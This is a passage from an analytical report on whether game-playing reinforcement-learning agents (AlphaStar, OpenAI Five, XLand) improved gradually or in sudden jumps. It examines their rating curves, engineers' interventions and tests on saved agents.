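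The exploiters also show that a change of strategy doesn't necessarily make an agent stronger. The main exploiters kept producing new mixes of units while their ratings fell. Some of that variety came from restarting their training, but the chart of their units would still be a very misleading measure of their progress.

### The version of January 2019

DeepMind described a clearer sequence of strategies for the preliminary version of AlphaStar, which played only Protoss and trained for 14 days. Each new agent in the league started as a copy of an existing one, and the original stayed in the league as a frozen opponent.

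According to DeepMind, the agents favoured rushes early in training, using Photon Cannons or Dark Templars, soldiers that an opponent can't see without a detector. A rush can win at once against an unprepared opponent but leaves the attacker behind if it fails. The agents later gave these attacks up. Some built more workers than usual at a base to strengthen their economy, while others sacrificed two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers.

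This is what one would expect if the best reply changed as opponents learned to defend themselves. But DeepMind doesn't say when the rushes disappeared, so the change may have taken hours or most of a week.

DeepMind's chart of AlphaStar's estimated matchmaking rating (MMR) shows a steady climb. The imitation-trained agents start at around 3,000. The chart marks AlphaStar's wins over two professionals, Dario Wünsch at about 5,500 around day 9 and Grzegorz Komincz at nearly 7,000 near day 14. The rating therefore rises by about 280 points a day before the first win and about 300 a day between the two. The agents seem to have improved at a nearly constant rate while replacing their early rushes with quite different strategies. However, three approximate points can't rule out a jump lasting a day or two, and the ratings are DeepMind's own estimates, not public rankings.

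A second chart shows changes in the units built by the league's Nash mixture. Unlike the later charts of individual learners, it can change without any network learning a new strategy, because one agent can replace another in the mixture. DeepMind also adjusted the agents' individual goals during training, including goals to build more of a certain unit, which may explain some of the changes. A third chart tracks the mixture across about 600 agents. The newest agents have the most weight, as in the chart from the 44-day run.

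Whether these shifts count as abrupt depends partly on whether time is measured in days or in games. DeepMind reports that agents experienced up to 200 years of play. In an online Q&A, Vinyals said this was about 10 million games, the maximum for any agent in the league. Over 14 days, that is about 30,000 games an hour. If such an agent adopted a strategy in a single day, the change would have taken some 700,000 games, far more than any person could play.

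AlphaStar agents improved faster when they had strong opponents from the start. In a follow-up experiment, DeepMind trained two new agents, one of which had to use a camera, against the existing league. Both started from imitation learning and passed 7,000 MMR within seven days, while the league had taken about 14 days to get near that level. If they started at about 3,000 MMR, they gained more than 570 points a day, roughly twice the league's original rate. Someone who saw only the new agents' training curves might credit a better learning method instead of the stronger opponents.

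### Strategies learned from people

AlphaStar's agents already played well before any of these records began. After the main stage of imitation and before the 44-day run, DeepMind trained them further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. This raised their win rate against the Elite bot from 87% to 96% in Protoss-versus-Protoss games.

Cannon and Dark Templar rushes were familiar to human players, so the preliminary agents had probably been trained on recorded games that included them. When those agents first favoured rushes and then abandoned them, they may have been changing how often they used strategies they had already learned. That would make a quick shift less surprising, because a strategy that an agent already uses in 1% of games can become common much faster than one it has almost never tried.

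Some of AlphaStar's strategies did not come from human players. Wünsch said after his matches that the agents had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of before. DeepMind could have separated new strategies from revived human ones by measuring how often the imitation-trained network used each strategy before reinforcement learning, then tracking that frequency through the saved copies. Its unit charts nearly do this for army composition, but they don't show whether an agent used Stalkers in a new way or an old one.

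## OpenAI Five's training record

OpenAI Five trained without human games or exploiters, both of which complicate AlphaStar's record. The main difficulty is separating what the agent learned from what its engineers changed during the run. Rerun helps because OpenAI trained it in a game that stayed the same.

### Opponents that changed gradually

OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against past versions of itself, sampled according to their quality scores. Every ten iterations (of 32 network updates each), a copy of the agent joined the pool of past versions and received the highest score in it. The copy's score then fell each time the current agent beat it.

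Because the update rule corrects for how often the system draws each version, how fast a version's score falls depends only on how easy it is to beat. If the current agent wins a share w of its games against a version, that version's score falls on average by 0.01 · w/N for each game the agent plays against any past version, where N is the size of the pool. In a pool of 1,000 versions, if one always loses to the current agent and another wins half its games, the system draws the easy version only 37% as often as the hard one after about 200,000 such games. At the run's average of 250 years of play a day, this takes about eight hours.

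The mix of opponents therefore shows how fast the agent is improving, because the faster it improves, the sooner its past versions become easy to beat and drop out. Berner and colleagues compared the mix at versions 1,001, 7,001 and 14,001, and found that it came to include many more past versions. They conclude that progress slowed after an initial period. Surgery is unlikely to have caused the slowdown, because the first change they list came much later, at iteration 81,821.

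The mix of opponents is a less useful guide late in training. If the pool kept every copy, it held about 22,000 by the end. The same shift between an easy and a hard opponent would then take about a week, so a sudden improvement would hardly show in the mix at first.

AlphaStar's main agents could suddenly face a fully developed attack strategy when a saved exploiter joined the league. OpenAI Five's opponents did not change so abruptly, because each new copy of the agent was saved only ten iterations after the previous one. Its engineers caused the sudden changes in its training games.

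### The rating curve

OpenAI's chart plots the agent's TrueSkill rating against training compute, measured in petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for one day). The rating rises steeply to about 200, then more slowly. The curve bends near 600 petaflop/s-days, and the rating reaches 254 at about 770, when the agent beat OG.

How steep the early rise looks depends on the horizontal axis as well as the rating scale. OpenAI (2019) reported that the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the August 2018 version. By the formula used earlier for Rerun, that is a gap of about 30 points, which puts the August version at about 224. The agent had by then made nearly nine tenths of its total gain, but the share of the run it had completed depends on how training is measured.

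| Measure of training | Share completed by 22 August 2018 |
|---|---|
| Computing power | about 13% |
| Calendar days | 18% |
| Years of play | 22% |
| Iterations | about 40% |

Much of the difference arose because the engineers enlarged the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million on 26 August, so every later iteration needed more computing power. The early rise would look about a third as steep if plotted against iterations instead of computing power. The figure of 224 is approximate. OpenAI notes that the comparison favours the later version, which had trained on the current update of Dota 2.

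OpenAI Five's slow improvement after August fits the view of the machine-learning blogger Irpan (2019) that going from semi-professional to professional level mostly takes training time and steady improvement. In June 2018, Irpan had predicted from OpenAI's early curves that skill would keep rising with more training, though perhaps more slowly.

OpenAI collected enough data to look for jumps in skill over short periods. It rated a version about every two hours, using 750 games against reference agents of similar strength. That many games should determine a rating to within about one point, so a gain of five points in a day would have stood out. Berner and colleagues published the rating curve but did not report its largest daily gain.

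The curve also leaves out some failures. When a surgery made training go wrong, the engineers went back to an earlier version of the agent, and the list of surgeries omits these failed attempts. Because of such returns and restarts, the run's 180 days of training took 296 calendar days. The published history is therefore probably smoother than what the engineers saw.

### Surgery and phasing-in

The simplest kind of surgery enlarges part of the network. Suppose one layer turns its inputs x into values y, and the next layer turns those into z:

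y = W₁x + B₁

z = W₂y + B₂

To enlarge the first layer, the engineers filled the new rows of W₁ and B₁ with random numbers and set the new columns of W₂ to zero. The new units then had no effect on the second layer's output, z, so the agent played as before. If the new units were useful, training changed the zeros. The engineers used the same method to add new inputs, such as the time until certain creatures appear.

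The method couldn't be exact when OpenAI doubled the network's memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units, because the memory feeds back into itself. OpenAI gave the new connections small random values, as large as possible without noticeably lowering the agent's rating. After a surgery, they kept the learning rate at zero for several hours, so that the agent played without learning while the system settled.

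Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) estimate in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* that training would have taken 40 months instead of 10 if the OpenAI Five team had retrained from scratch after each of 20 major surgeries. Berner and colleagues call the same comparison naive, since the team would have made fewer changes if each one had required two months of retraining.

A successful surgery should leave the agent's strength unchanged at first, but it can affect what the agent learns next. OpenAI (2018) gives the example of wards, items that players place on the map to see what happens there. A single part of the network controlled both where a hero walked and where it placed a ward, and heroes often dropped wards in the direction they seemed to be walking. The engineers split that part into two identical copies so that the agent could learn the two skills separately.

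Changes to the game are harder to make smoothly. One example is buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately. A hand-written script originally decided when to use it. When the engineers gave the network control of buyback in every game at once, the network used it worse than the script had. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which teammates and opponents misused buyback, and its overall skill fell significantly.

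The best way to play had changed because every player in the training games had changed at once. To avoid this, the engineers slowly increased the share of games with buyback from 0% to 100%. If the rating fell, they went back and tried a slower increase. They introduced other new features the same way when they could, although the agent often adapted well to a new version of Dota 2 without a gradual introduction.

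Phasing in new actions didn't always work. Sometimes the agent quickly learned to avoid a new action before it had found the few situations in which the action helped. A similar exploration barrier keeps a StarCraft agent from learning to use aircraft.

### The bend near 600 petaflop/s-days

Berner and colleagues believe the bend comes partly from the transfer of buyback and the move to Dota 2 version 7.20, combined with the way they rated old agents. Their list includes many other changes from around the same time.

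| Date | Iteration | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2018 | 185,749 | Divine Rapier (a weapon); better information about enemy heroes that are out of sight |
| 10 December 2018 | 193,701 | Information about temporary effects on units other than heroes |
| 14 December 2018 | 196,800 | Control of buyback; using items on teammates; information about lines of sight and the next item to buy |
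| 20 December 2018 | 203,241 | Dota 2 version 7.20, with a changed map, new items and an extra item slot |
| 23 January 2019 | 211,191 | Better information about spells that affect an area, how long effects last, and one item |
| 5 April 2019 | 220,076 | Dota 2 version 7.21, with new items and abilities |

The four sets of changes came between 28 November and 20 December, too close together for the curve alone to show how much each contributed.

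The rating method could produce a bend in the curve even if the agent kept learning at the same speed. OpenAI tested every version in the final game, including versions that had never trained on the new map or with the new items. If this unfamiliarity lowered the rating of every version from before the update by five points, the slope of the earlier curve would stay the same. But the agent would gain five extra points as it got used to the new game, so the curve would steepen for a while.

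Whether this counts as a capability jump depends on the measure. The agent gets better at the final version of Dota 2, but it may only be regaining skill it had in the older version. Testing the same agents in both versions would distinguish new skill from regained skill, but in April 2019 OpenAI said it could compare agents from different versions of the game only by testing them on the current one.

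### Training settings

The engineers also changed how the agent learned. One setting, called team spirit, determined how far the five heroes shared their rewards. If hero i earned ρ_i and the team's average was ρ_mean, the hero received

r_i = (1 − τ) · ρ_i + τ · ρ_mean

where τ is the team spirit. At 0, each hero kept only what it had earned, and at 1 all five shared everything equally. OpenAI raised it from 0.3 to 1 over the run. In small experiments, agents with a team spirit of 0 learned fastest at the very beginning, but 0.5 worked best once they had reached a rating of 150 to 175.

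Another setting, the horizon, determined how much the agent valued later rewards. A reward t seconds away counts for about e^(−t/H) of its full value, where H is the horizon in seconds. OpenAI raised the horizon from 60 seconds to 840, which increased the weight of a reward ten minutes away from less than 0.01% to about 49%.

Berner and colleagues took a trained agent with a horizon of 3 minutes and continued its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons, up to 12 minutes, produced higher win rates against the original agent than continuing at 3 minutes did. All the branches started from the same agent, so the experiment is good evidence that lengthening the horizon can make an agent stronger.

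The main run has no such comparison, and it is harder to interpret because the engineers adjusted settings when they saw improvement level off. If progress picked up afterwards, the new setting may have helped, or the agent may have been about to improve anyway. In the last days before the August 2018 tournament, the engineers also changed the learning rate repeatedly, hoping for a surprising improvement. Berner and colleagues later judged this a poor way to choose a learning rate.

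The detailed rewards may have made progress smoother. When OpenAI (2018) rewarded a one-on-one agent only for winning or losing, the agent learned about ten times more slowly and partly stalled midway, unlike "the smooth learning curves we usually see". A five-hero agent trained this way still reached a rating of 155, well above the hand-written script. It seemed weaker early in the game but had learned to coordinate fights late in the game.

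### Rerun

OpenAI trained Rerun from 18 May to 12 July 2019, using the final game version and network architecture from the start. Rerun needed about 150 petaflop/s-days, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five, and eventually won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The comparison somewhat overstates Rerun's efficiency, because its design and settings relied on lessons from the longer run.

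The game and network stayed the same, but the engineers changed four settings, each over a day or two. They began raising team spirit on day 13 and the horizon on day 20. They began lowering a reward for varied, partly random choices on day 33 and the learning rate on day 42. Rerun's rating rose fast for the first 13 days, then by about 3 points a day until day 20, 1 a day until day 33, and 1.4 a day until day 42. Less random play may explain the slight acceleration after day 33, but the acceleration added only a few points, and runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points.

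Rerun's curve was probably smoother than OpenAI Five's, although Berner and colleagues don't measure the smoothness of either. They explain a bend in OpenAI Five's curve but mention none in Rerun's, and Rerun's five published ratings suggest no bend as large after the early slowdown. Rerun always trained in the version of the game used for the ratings, so unfamiliar maps or items should not have bent its curve. But it also never had to learn a new action midway, so its smoothness can't show whether the unfamiliar maps and items or the new action caused the bend in OpenAI Five's curve.

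OpenAI Five levelled off below Rerun's final strength. Rerun was still improving when OpenAI stopped it, so neither the game nor the learning method caused the plateau. Something in OpenAI Five's history, such as its many surgeries or experimental settings, had probably made further improvement hard.

### The Divine Rapier

Rerun's smooth progress also depended on banning the Divine Rapier, a valuable weapon that drops when its owner dies and that anyone, including the enemy, can then pick up. When OpenAI first trained Rerun with every item from the final game, the reward and the rating began to fall as agents used the Rapier. The engineers repeated the experiment without it, and the rating kept rising.

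This is one of the clearest cases of an identifiable change affecting strength, because OpenAI compared training with and without the item. It is also a case in which agents changed how they played and became weaker. Berner and colleagues don't say how far or how quickly the rating fell, or whether they repeated each version of the experiment.

Berner and colleagues suspect that the order of events mattered. OpenAI Five met the Rapier only after its team spirit had reached 1, while Rerun started with a team spirit of 0.3. If each hero keeps most of its own reward, a weapon that can change hands may make rewards vary more, making it harder for the agent to predict how well it will do. Training with the Rapier and a team spirit of 1 from the start would test this explanation, but they report no such test.

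### Changes in playing style

Most of what OpenAI reported about changes in strategy comes from people watching games. In June 2018, it described how agents that start from random play usually develop. In the first games, their heroes wander aimlessly. After several hours of training, the agents collect resources and fight over the middle of the map. After several days, they use basic human strategies, such as moving heroes between areas to gain an advantage. Later, they become good at attacking as a group of five.

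The agent played 180 years of Dota 2 a day, or 7.5 years an hour, so a change that took a few hours still took a lot of practice. Some changes may also have seemed sudden because nobody was watching. One engineer left an agent training to play in teams of two over a holiday. When he or she returned, it had learned to slow down its own soldiers by walking in front of them, a useful technique among human players, which may have taken it an hour or a week to learn.

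Berner and colleagues describe the main run's playing style from comments by human players, and warn that style is hard to analyse rigorously. Early in training, OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to collecting resources for later. It could win in under 20 minutes if it got ahead, but had no way to recover if it fell behind. Later in training, it still relied on group fights when it had a big advantage, but when behind it avoided them and collected resources. It also began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams do.

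A rule change may explain part of this. In early matches, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the couriers constantly brought healing items, so heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have retreated. This led to the agent's high-pressure style. In mid-August 2018 the engineers switched to one courier per team, which made constant attack less practical. The longer horizon may also have made the agent more willing to give up a fight for a later advantage.

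Team spirit could similarly explain the concentration of resources. Suppose a hero can collect a reward of 1 or leave it to a stronger teammate. With a team spirit of 0.3, the hero receives 0.76 if it takes the reward and 0.06 if it leaves it. With a team spirit of 1, it receives 0.2 either way, so it loses nothing by leaving the reward. However, OpenAI also raised team spirit to 1 when training the June 2018 agent, which was known for giving weaker heroes unusually large amounts of gold and experience. A high team spirit therefore isn't enough by itself to produce the later style.

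OpenAI could have tested these explanations by counting group fights and measuring each hero's share of the gold in saved versions from before and after each change. It could also have checked whether Rerun, which had one courier from the start, went through the same early phase. Without these measurements, it isn't clear whether the style changed over days or months.

At one stage, the engineers noticed that all five heroes stayed together in one of the three lanes, the paths that connect the two bases, and fought anyone who came. This brought quick gains but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. The engineers began assigning each hero to certain lanes at random and penalizing it for leaving them during the first part of a game. Each second in the wrong lane subtracted as much reward as gaining 25 gold added.

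OpenAI had introduced this remedy by 25 June 2018, five days before the main run began, so the bunching first appeared in an earlier agent. The remedy may not have been necessary, since agents with and without lane assignments improved at about the same rate in a later small-scale experiment. But that experiment measured ratings, not how often heroes bunched together, so it can't show whether the penalty changed the agents' strategy.

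Roshan is a powerful creature that stays in one place on the map and belongs to neither team. Early agents were too weak to defeat it, and by the time they were strong enough they had learned to stay away. The engineers therefore randomized its health in each training game, between zero and the normal level.

A simplified calculation shows why this helps. OpenAI gave every hero a reward of 5 when its team gained the item Roshan drops, and a penalty of 1 to each hero that died. If a failed attempt kills the whole team, attacking raises the expected reward only if it succeeds more than one time in six. A team that always loses to a healthy Roshan therefore learns to avoid it. But if the team can beat Roshan at up to 20% of normal health, and its health is spread evenly between zero and full, a fifth of attempts succeed. That is enough to reward further practice, and the team can take on a healthier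 Roshan as it improves.

In July 2018, OpenAI said it had taught the agent complex skills by adding new features and randomizations, and that the agent now played with Roshan and wards. The engineers had helped the agent get past an exploration barrier. OpenAI published no comparison with training in which Roshan had normal health, and no record of how often the agent attacked Roshan as it learned.

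### Measurements inside the network

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, measured some changes directly, using versions between 0 and 56,000 of an agent trained from scratch. The network represents each action as a list of numbers, and they checked how similar these lists were for pairs of actions with similar uses. All the pairs started out equally dissimilar. Their similarity had clearly increased by about version 5,000 and levelled off around version 30,000. At Rerun's pace, these are about day 4 and day 24.

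OpenAI also trained small additional networks to predict coming events from the agent's internal memory. Predictions of which enemy buildings the agent's team would destroy reached their best accuracy by version 10,000, while predictions of the enemy team's successes kept improving until the end of training. The agent's estimates of its chance of winning a recorded game gradually approached those of the version that beat OG.

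Different kinds of knowledge therefore developed over different periods, which would help to keep overall progress smooth even if some developed quickly. But the comparisons of winning chances use versions thousands of iterations (several days of training) apart, so they could miss a sudden change in between. The measurements also show what information the network contained, but not what strategy it used.

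### Engineers and learning

The steep early rise came mainly from learning, though the rating scale and the choice of horizontal axis exaggerated it. Rerun gained 210 points in its first 13 days without surgery or any of its later changes in settings. The bend near 600 petaflop/s-days probably came much more from what the engineers did. They had just changed the game, and they then rated old agents in a version those agents had never practised. The agent also had to learn the new version, but the bend isn't good evidence that it suddenly discovered a better strategy. The final plateau also seems to have come from how OpenAI developed the agent, since Rerun's rating rose well above it.

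It is harder to tell how much of the change in playing style came from the agent's learning and how much from the engineers' changes. The agent found its tactics by playing, but the engineers changed the couriers, the shared rewards, the horizon and Roshan's health, all of which affected which tactics were rewarded. The Rapier experiment and the comparison of horizons are the best evidence that such changes affected strength. The move away from early group fights is known only from observers' impressions and has several plausible causes.

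## XLand's generations and the tests on saved agents

OpenAI's engineers decided when to change OpenAI Five's training. In XLand, automatic rules made many of the changes by repeatedly selecting new tasks for each agent and replacing weaker agents with copies of stronger ones. DeepMind's researchers intervened mainly between generations, when they started new networks and, once, changed what the agents were rewarded for. Any of these changes can alter the slope of a learning curve or cause a sudden step in it.

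### Three time scales

A reinforcement learning rule called V-MPO adjusts the network's parameters on the shortest timescale, that of seconds. Each agent learns from about 50,000 steps of play per second, the equivalent of 55 full episodes.

Over hours, the system changes the tasks. It generates a candidate task, then has the agent play ten episodes of it and a player that acts at random play another ten. The agent trains on the task only if the results pass three tests:

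1. The agent rarely scores high, so the task isn't too easy.
2. The agent usually beats the random player, so the task isn't too hard.
3. The random player scores poorly, so the task takes some skill.

In one example limit from Stooke and colleagues, a task would be rejected if the agent earned more than 450 of the 900 possible points in any of its ten episodes. Another would require the agent to beat the random player by more than 2 points in all ten. If 95% of the agent's episodes fall between these limits, the task passes the first two tests about 60% of the time. At 80% it passes 11% of the time, and at 50% almost never. A task would thus gradually enter the training mixture as the agent became reliable at it, then gradually leave as the agent mastered it.

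The system discards tasks that have become easy, so an agent's average training score is as poor a measure of its progress as a win rate in self-play.

After the first 500 million steps (nearly three hours), the system also compared the agents in the population about every half hour. From generation 3 on, one agent could replace another if it scored at least as well at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and the sum of its three scores was over 1% higher. The weaker agent received the stronger one's parameters, training tasks and settings. The system changed each setting with a probability of one half, for example by multiplying or dividing the learning rate by 1.2. These settings included the limits in the three tests, so the choice of tasks evolved along with the agents.

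After receiving a copy, an agent couldn't receive another for about 83 minutes, so copying could cause a jump in a single agent's curve every hour or two. The best agent's score is safer to follow because copying only overwrites weaker agents.

The longest timescale was the generation, which lasted days or weeks. The final generation's 200 billion steps took about 46 days at 50,000 steps per second. A new generation's networks imitated the previous generation's best agent for the first 4 billion steps, or about 22 hours, and then learned only from their own play.

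That agent also joined the pool of fellow players. The pool stayed the same within a generation, so XLand agents never met a new opponent in mid-training, whereas AlphaStar's main agents did when a saved exploiter joined the league. The mixture of players and games still changed, because from generation 3 on, task selection favoured stronger fellow players and more competitive games as the agents improved.

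### How the scores work

For each goal, Stooke and colleagues take an agent's average reward in the least favourable case, meaning with the fellow players and opposing goals that hurt it most. They then divide by the best result that any blend of known agents achieves under the same conditions:

normalised score = agent's worst-case reward / best worst-case reward of the known agents

If the known agents can earn 400 points on a goal, an agent gets a score of 75% for earning 300. Sorting an agent's scores from lowest to highest gives the normalised percentiles described earlier.

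During training, each generation added to the set of known agents, so the best result, which was the divisor for each score, could rise. If a new agent raised the best result from 400 to 500, an older agent with a result of 300 would fall from 75% to 60%, even if its play had not changed. The researchers needed a moving standard to keep selecting better agents, but it makes training scores from different generations hard to compare.

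The published results avoid this problem because they come from a separate test set that never changed. It pairs each of 1,678 combinations of a world and a game with each of seven fellow players, making 11,746 tasks. One fellow player never moves, one acts at random, and the others are agents from earlier in the project. An agent can score above 100% by doing better than the agents whose results set the fixed divisor, so such a score doesn't mean perfect or superhuman play.

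Participation is simpler. It is the share of tasks on which an agent earns any reward at all, even for a single step.

### Results after generations 2 and 5

| Best agent | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| After generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| After generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

Participation had little room to rise after generation 2. The final agent earned some reward on every test task except those that people couldn't solve either, such as making an uncooperative player hold an object. Participation could therefore reach only about 95%, and the generation 2 agent was already within four percentage points of that.

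The 10th percentile rose much more, partly because it started just above the zeros. After generation 2, the agent scored zero on 9% of tasks. Suppose it had then learned to do well on some of these, amounting to 4% of all tasks, and improved on nothing else. Its new 10th percentile would equal its old 14th, which could be much higher. A modest gain in participation can therefore raise the 10th percentile a lot, even if the agent is no more reliable on the other tasks.

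Two rows are too few to show whether progress was sudden. Stooke and colleagues followed one generation 5 agent at every percentile throughout its training and describe its learning of new behaviours as consistent. They don't report the largest gain over a short period, which would be the most direct evidence about jumps.

### Did generation 3 make a capability jump?

Generation 3 quickly passed generation 2's scores at the 10th percentile and the median. It also had a different objective from the first two generations, which trained with "self reward-play". This rewards an agent for achieving its goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. The reward at step t is |r_t − r_(t−1)|, where r is 1 when the goal holds and 0 when it doesn't.

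Self reward-play was meant to encourage exploration. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that moves objects around risks undoing a goal that already holds, so it may learn to leave things alone. Self reward-play rewards agents for changing the world, but it also trains them to leave the state that the test rewards.

Suppose an agent in a 900-step episode reaches its goal after 100 steps, and from then on the goal alternates between holding for 50 steps and not holding for 50. The agent earns 400 points. If it stopped after reaching the goal, it would earn 800, doubling its score without getting any better at finding objects, moving them or dealing with other players.

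The imitation method would have made this change especially easy, because new agents copied their teacher only at steps that followed an unrewarded state. Generation 3 could therefore learn how the earlier agent reached its goals without copying how it undid them.

Generation 3's gain is better described as a strategy shift caused by a new objective than as a capability jump. The median score rose quickly, but the earlier trend came from agents with a different objective, so it isn't a fair baseline. Some of the gain may still reflect new skill. The time each agent took to earn its first reward would help to separate new skill from the change in strategy, because an agent's later behaviour doesn't affect it, but the paper doesn't report those times.

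### New networks and old ones

Stooke and colleagues kept training generation 4 after choosing its best agent as the teacher for generation 5, and compared the two groups from that point on. As training continued, generation 5 outperformed generation 4 at the 10th percentile, both on average and in its best agent, even when generation 4 had trained for the same amount of time.

Starting again with a new network therefore helped, much as Rerun ended up stronger than OpenAI Five. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason, because generation 5 also had the best agent of generation 4 as an extra fellow player and an updated standard for deciding which agents to copy.

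The restarts make the early part of each generation's curve misleading. A new network begins with no skill and can acquire much of its teacher's ability in less than a day of imitation, so the steep early rise reflects skill the teacher already had. The curve shows new capability only after it passes the teacher's score, which the published charts mark with a dashed line.

### Removing parts of the training

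Stooke and colleagues tested how agents start learning by removing parts of the training method one after another. With the full method, agents trained from scratch reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps, which took less than four days. Participation fell significantly as the researchers removed task selection, then one feature of self reward-play, and then self reward-play altogether. With all of these removed, the agents learned nothing meaningful.

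XLand's agents had no human games to imitate, so they needed self reward-play and well-chosen tasks to get past the stage where random play almost never earns a reward. Like AlphaStar's failed run without human data, this run was too short to rule out a sudden improvement later.

The agents in a second set resembled generation 3. They first imitated a teacher that had used self reward-play, and they trained for 20 billion steps in all, about a tenth as many as the final generation. The researchers measured the change at the 10th percentile.

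- Replacing population-based copying with eight separate agents lowered the best agent's score by about 20%.
- Also replacing the network's goal-attention module lowered it by about another 30%. This module estimates the value of each way of satisfying a goal and helps the agent switch to the most promising one.
- Removing task selection, with the other parts kept constant, lowered performance by about 65%.

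Task selection made the largest difference. Without it, an agent spends much of its time on tasks it can't yet do at all or has already mastered, and learns little from either. But these results compare levels of performance and don't measure how evenly the agents improved. Task selection could make progress smoother by always supplying slightly harder tasks, or it could make an individual skill emerge faster by concentrating practice on it.

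### Changes in play between generations

The best agents of generations 4 and 5 played several hand-made tasks differently. In one task, an agent has to keep a sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope and earns nothing while holding it. The generation 4 agent kept lifting and dropping the sphere, and earned reward only while the sphere fell. The generation 5 agent threw the sphere up the slope and used its body to block it. It often trapped the sphere against a wall and then earned reward for the rest of the episode without moving.

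This is a clear change of strategy that could raise the score a great deal. The comparison is between two finished agents, so it doesn't show when the change happened. The newer agent might have learned to block the sphere in an hour or improved at it over several weeks.

In hide and seek, the older agent moved erratically as the hider, while the newer one moved away from the seeker and often put a raised platform between them. As the seeker, the older agent stood still once it saw its opponent, while the newer one kept following it.

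### Hide and seek among saved agents

To examine changes within a generation, Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of the generation 5 agent, 10 billion steps apart. They matched every copy with every other and with itself, which made 169 pairings. In hide and seek, each pairing played one episode in each of 1,000 worlds.

Later copies were generally better at both hiding and seeking, and the researchers saw no sign that agents forgot how to deal with earlier copies. The copies had never trained against one another, and hide and seek was not among the training games, though the agents had played games in which one player had to see another player who had a different goal. In OpenAI's separate hide-and-seek experiment, the agents trained on the game itself.

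The hiders and seekers seemed to take turns improving. Each role had its own Nash mixture of saved copies. At first, the seekers' mixture stayed on the earliest copy while the hiders' moved to newer and newer ones. Later, the hiders' mixture stopped moving and the seekers' moved to newer ones. The two alternated in this way several times.

Stooke and colleagues infer that the agent improved at hiding for a while and then at seeking, using skills from other tasks. The agent never practised against these opponents, so the alternation can't be a direct arms race between the two roles. It may arise partly because Nash mixtures are sensitive to tiny changes in results. If scores varied by about 250 points from one episode to the next, an average over 1,000 episodes would still be uncertain by about 8 points. Two almost equally good copies could then change places by chance.

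The copies were saved 10 billion steps apart, which took about 2.3 days, so the test can't show how quickly a skill appeared between two copies. If the first copy came after 10 billion steps, the last came after 130 billion, and the test didn't cover roughly the final third of training.

### Avoiding conflict and cooperating

A second test gave two agents partly conflicting goals. The first could earn reward by putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while the second needed the yellow sphere on a grey floor. The spheres were equally far from the first agent, so its only apparent reason to choose the purple one was to avoid competing for the yellow one.

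Agents saved later in training chose the purple sphere more often, but their reward did not clearly rise when each played against a copy of itself. The earliest saved agent, which didn't avoid conflict, earned less reward the more highly trained its opponent was.

This is weaker evidence than the hide-and-seek test because all the games, 1,000 episodes per pairing, took place in one world. The later copies may just have come to prefer the purple sphere in that layout, especially since agents can't see each other's goals. Swapping the colours would have tested this, but Stooke and colleagues don't report doing so.

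The third test was based on Chicken, a game named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each player can cooperate or try to dominate. In the version the researchers had in mind, both players get 1 if they cooperate. If only one tries to dominate, that player gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both try to dominate, they get nothing.

A goal in XLand either holds or doesn't, so a player can't earn 2 points in one step. The researchers instead gave players two ways to earn reward by dominating and one by cooperating. If an agent can already manage one way of dominating, a second adds little, so it gives up less by cooperating than one would expect from the two-to-one ratio. Cooperating is also safer, because the cooperative goal is compatible with anything the other player might pursue.

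Agents saved later in training cooperated more when they played against themselves, but they tended to dominate agents saved very early in training. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation needs two capable players. It is also possible that the agents had learned which option earned reward more reliably against a capable opponent. They had never trained against these saved agents, so either tendency must have come from other games.

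### Sudden solutions within an episode

One XLand agent changed its strategy within seconds. It had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor in a world with no ramp, a situation the world generator never produced in training. The agent moved around looking for a way up and began throwing objects. About five seconds into the episode, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with its gadget and used it as a ramp. Its prediction of future reward rose sharply as soon as it could see the pyramid.

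The network's parameters stayed fixed here and only its memory of the episode changed, so no training took place. The solution therefore can't count as a capability jump, even though a spectator would see the agent go almost at once from having no way up to having one.

Chance may explain much of the result. Suppose each throw has a 2% chance of producing a usable ramp. An agent that makes five throws per episode would succeed in about 10% of episodes, and one that makes thirty would succeed in about 45%, even if neither knows what a ramp is for. The success rate would rise gradually as agents became more willing to keep trying.

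Other results suggest that the skill was unreliable. The agent earned no reward on one of the paper's hand-made tasks, which requires agents to use objects to reach a higher floor. It also failed when it needed to build several ramps.

The agent used similar trial and error on a puzzle with three cubes. It had to put the black and yellow cubes near the purple one but not near each other. It kept rearranging the cubes for about 40 seconds and stopped when it came upon an arrangement that worked. It never received its reward as an input, so it had to recognize success from what it saw.

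To find out whether agents suddenly learned to build ramps, researchers could test every saved copy in hundreds of worlds without ramps and record how often each succeeded. Unlike a single successful episode, a success rate that stayed near zero for several copies and then reached 60% in the next would be evidence of a jump during training.

DeepMind's next version of the project made adaptation within a task its main aim. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA (Adaptive Agent), which trained in an extended XLand with richer rules. AdA can attempt a task several times, and it keeps its memory when the world resets after each attempt. If it fails at first and succeeds on the third try, its score rises sharply without any change to its parameters. Anyone plotting a learning curve for such an agent therefore has to state whether the curve covers attempts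 at one task or the whole of training.

### Half an hour of extra training

XLand has one example of fast learning in which the parameters changed. Stooke and colleagues trained the final agent separately on individual hand-made tasks for 100 million steps each, or about half an hour. Its average reward rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum. Agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps averaged about 9% and earned nothing on most tasks.

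In one task, another player followed the agent, and the agent had to lead that player onto a particular floor. The original agent never earned any reward. After half an hour of extra training, about 1/2,000 of the training it had received in generation 5, it earned reward consistently.

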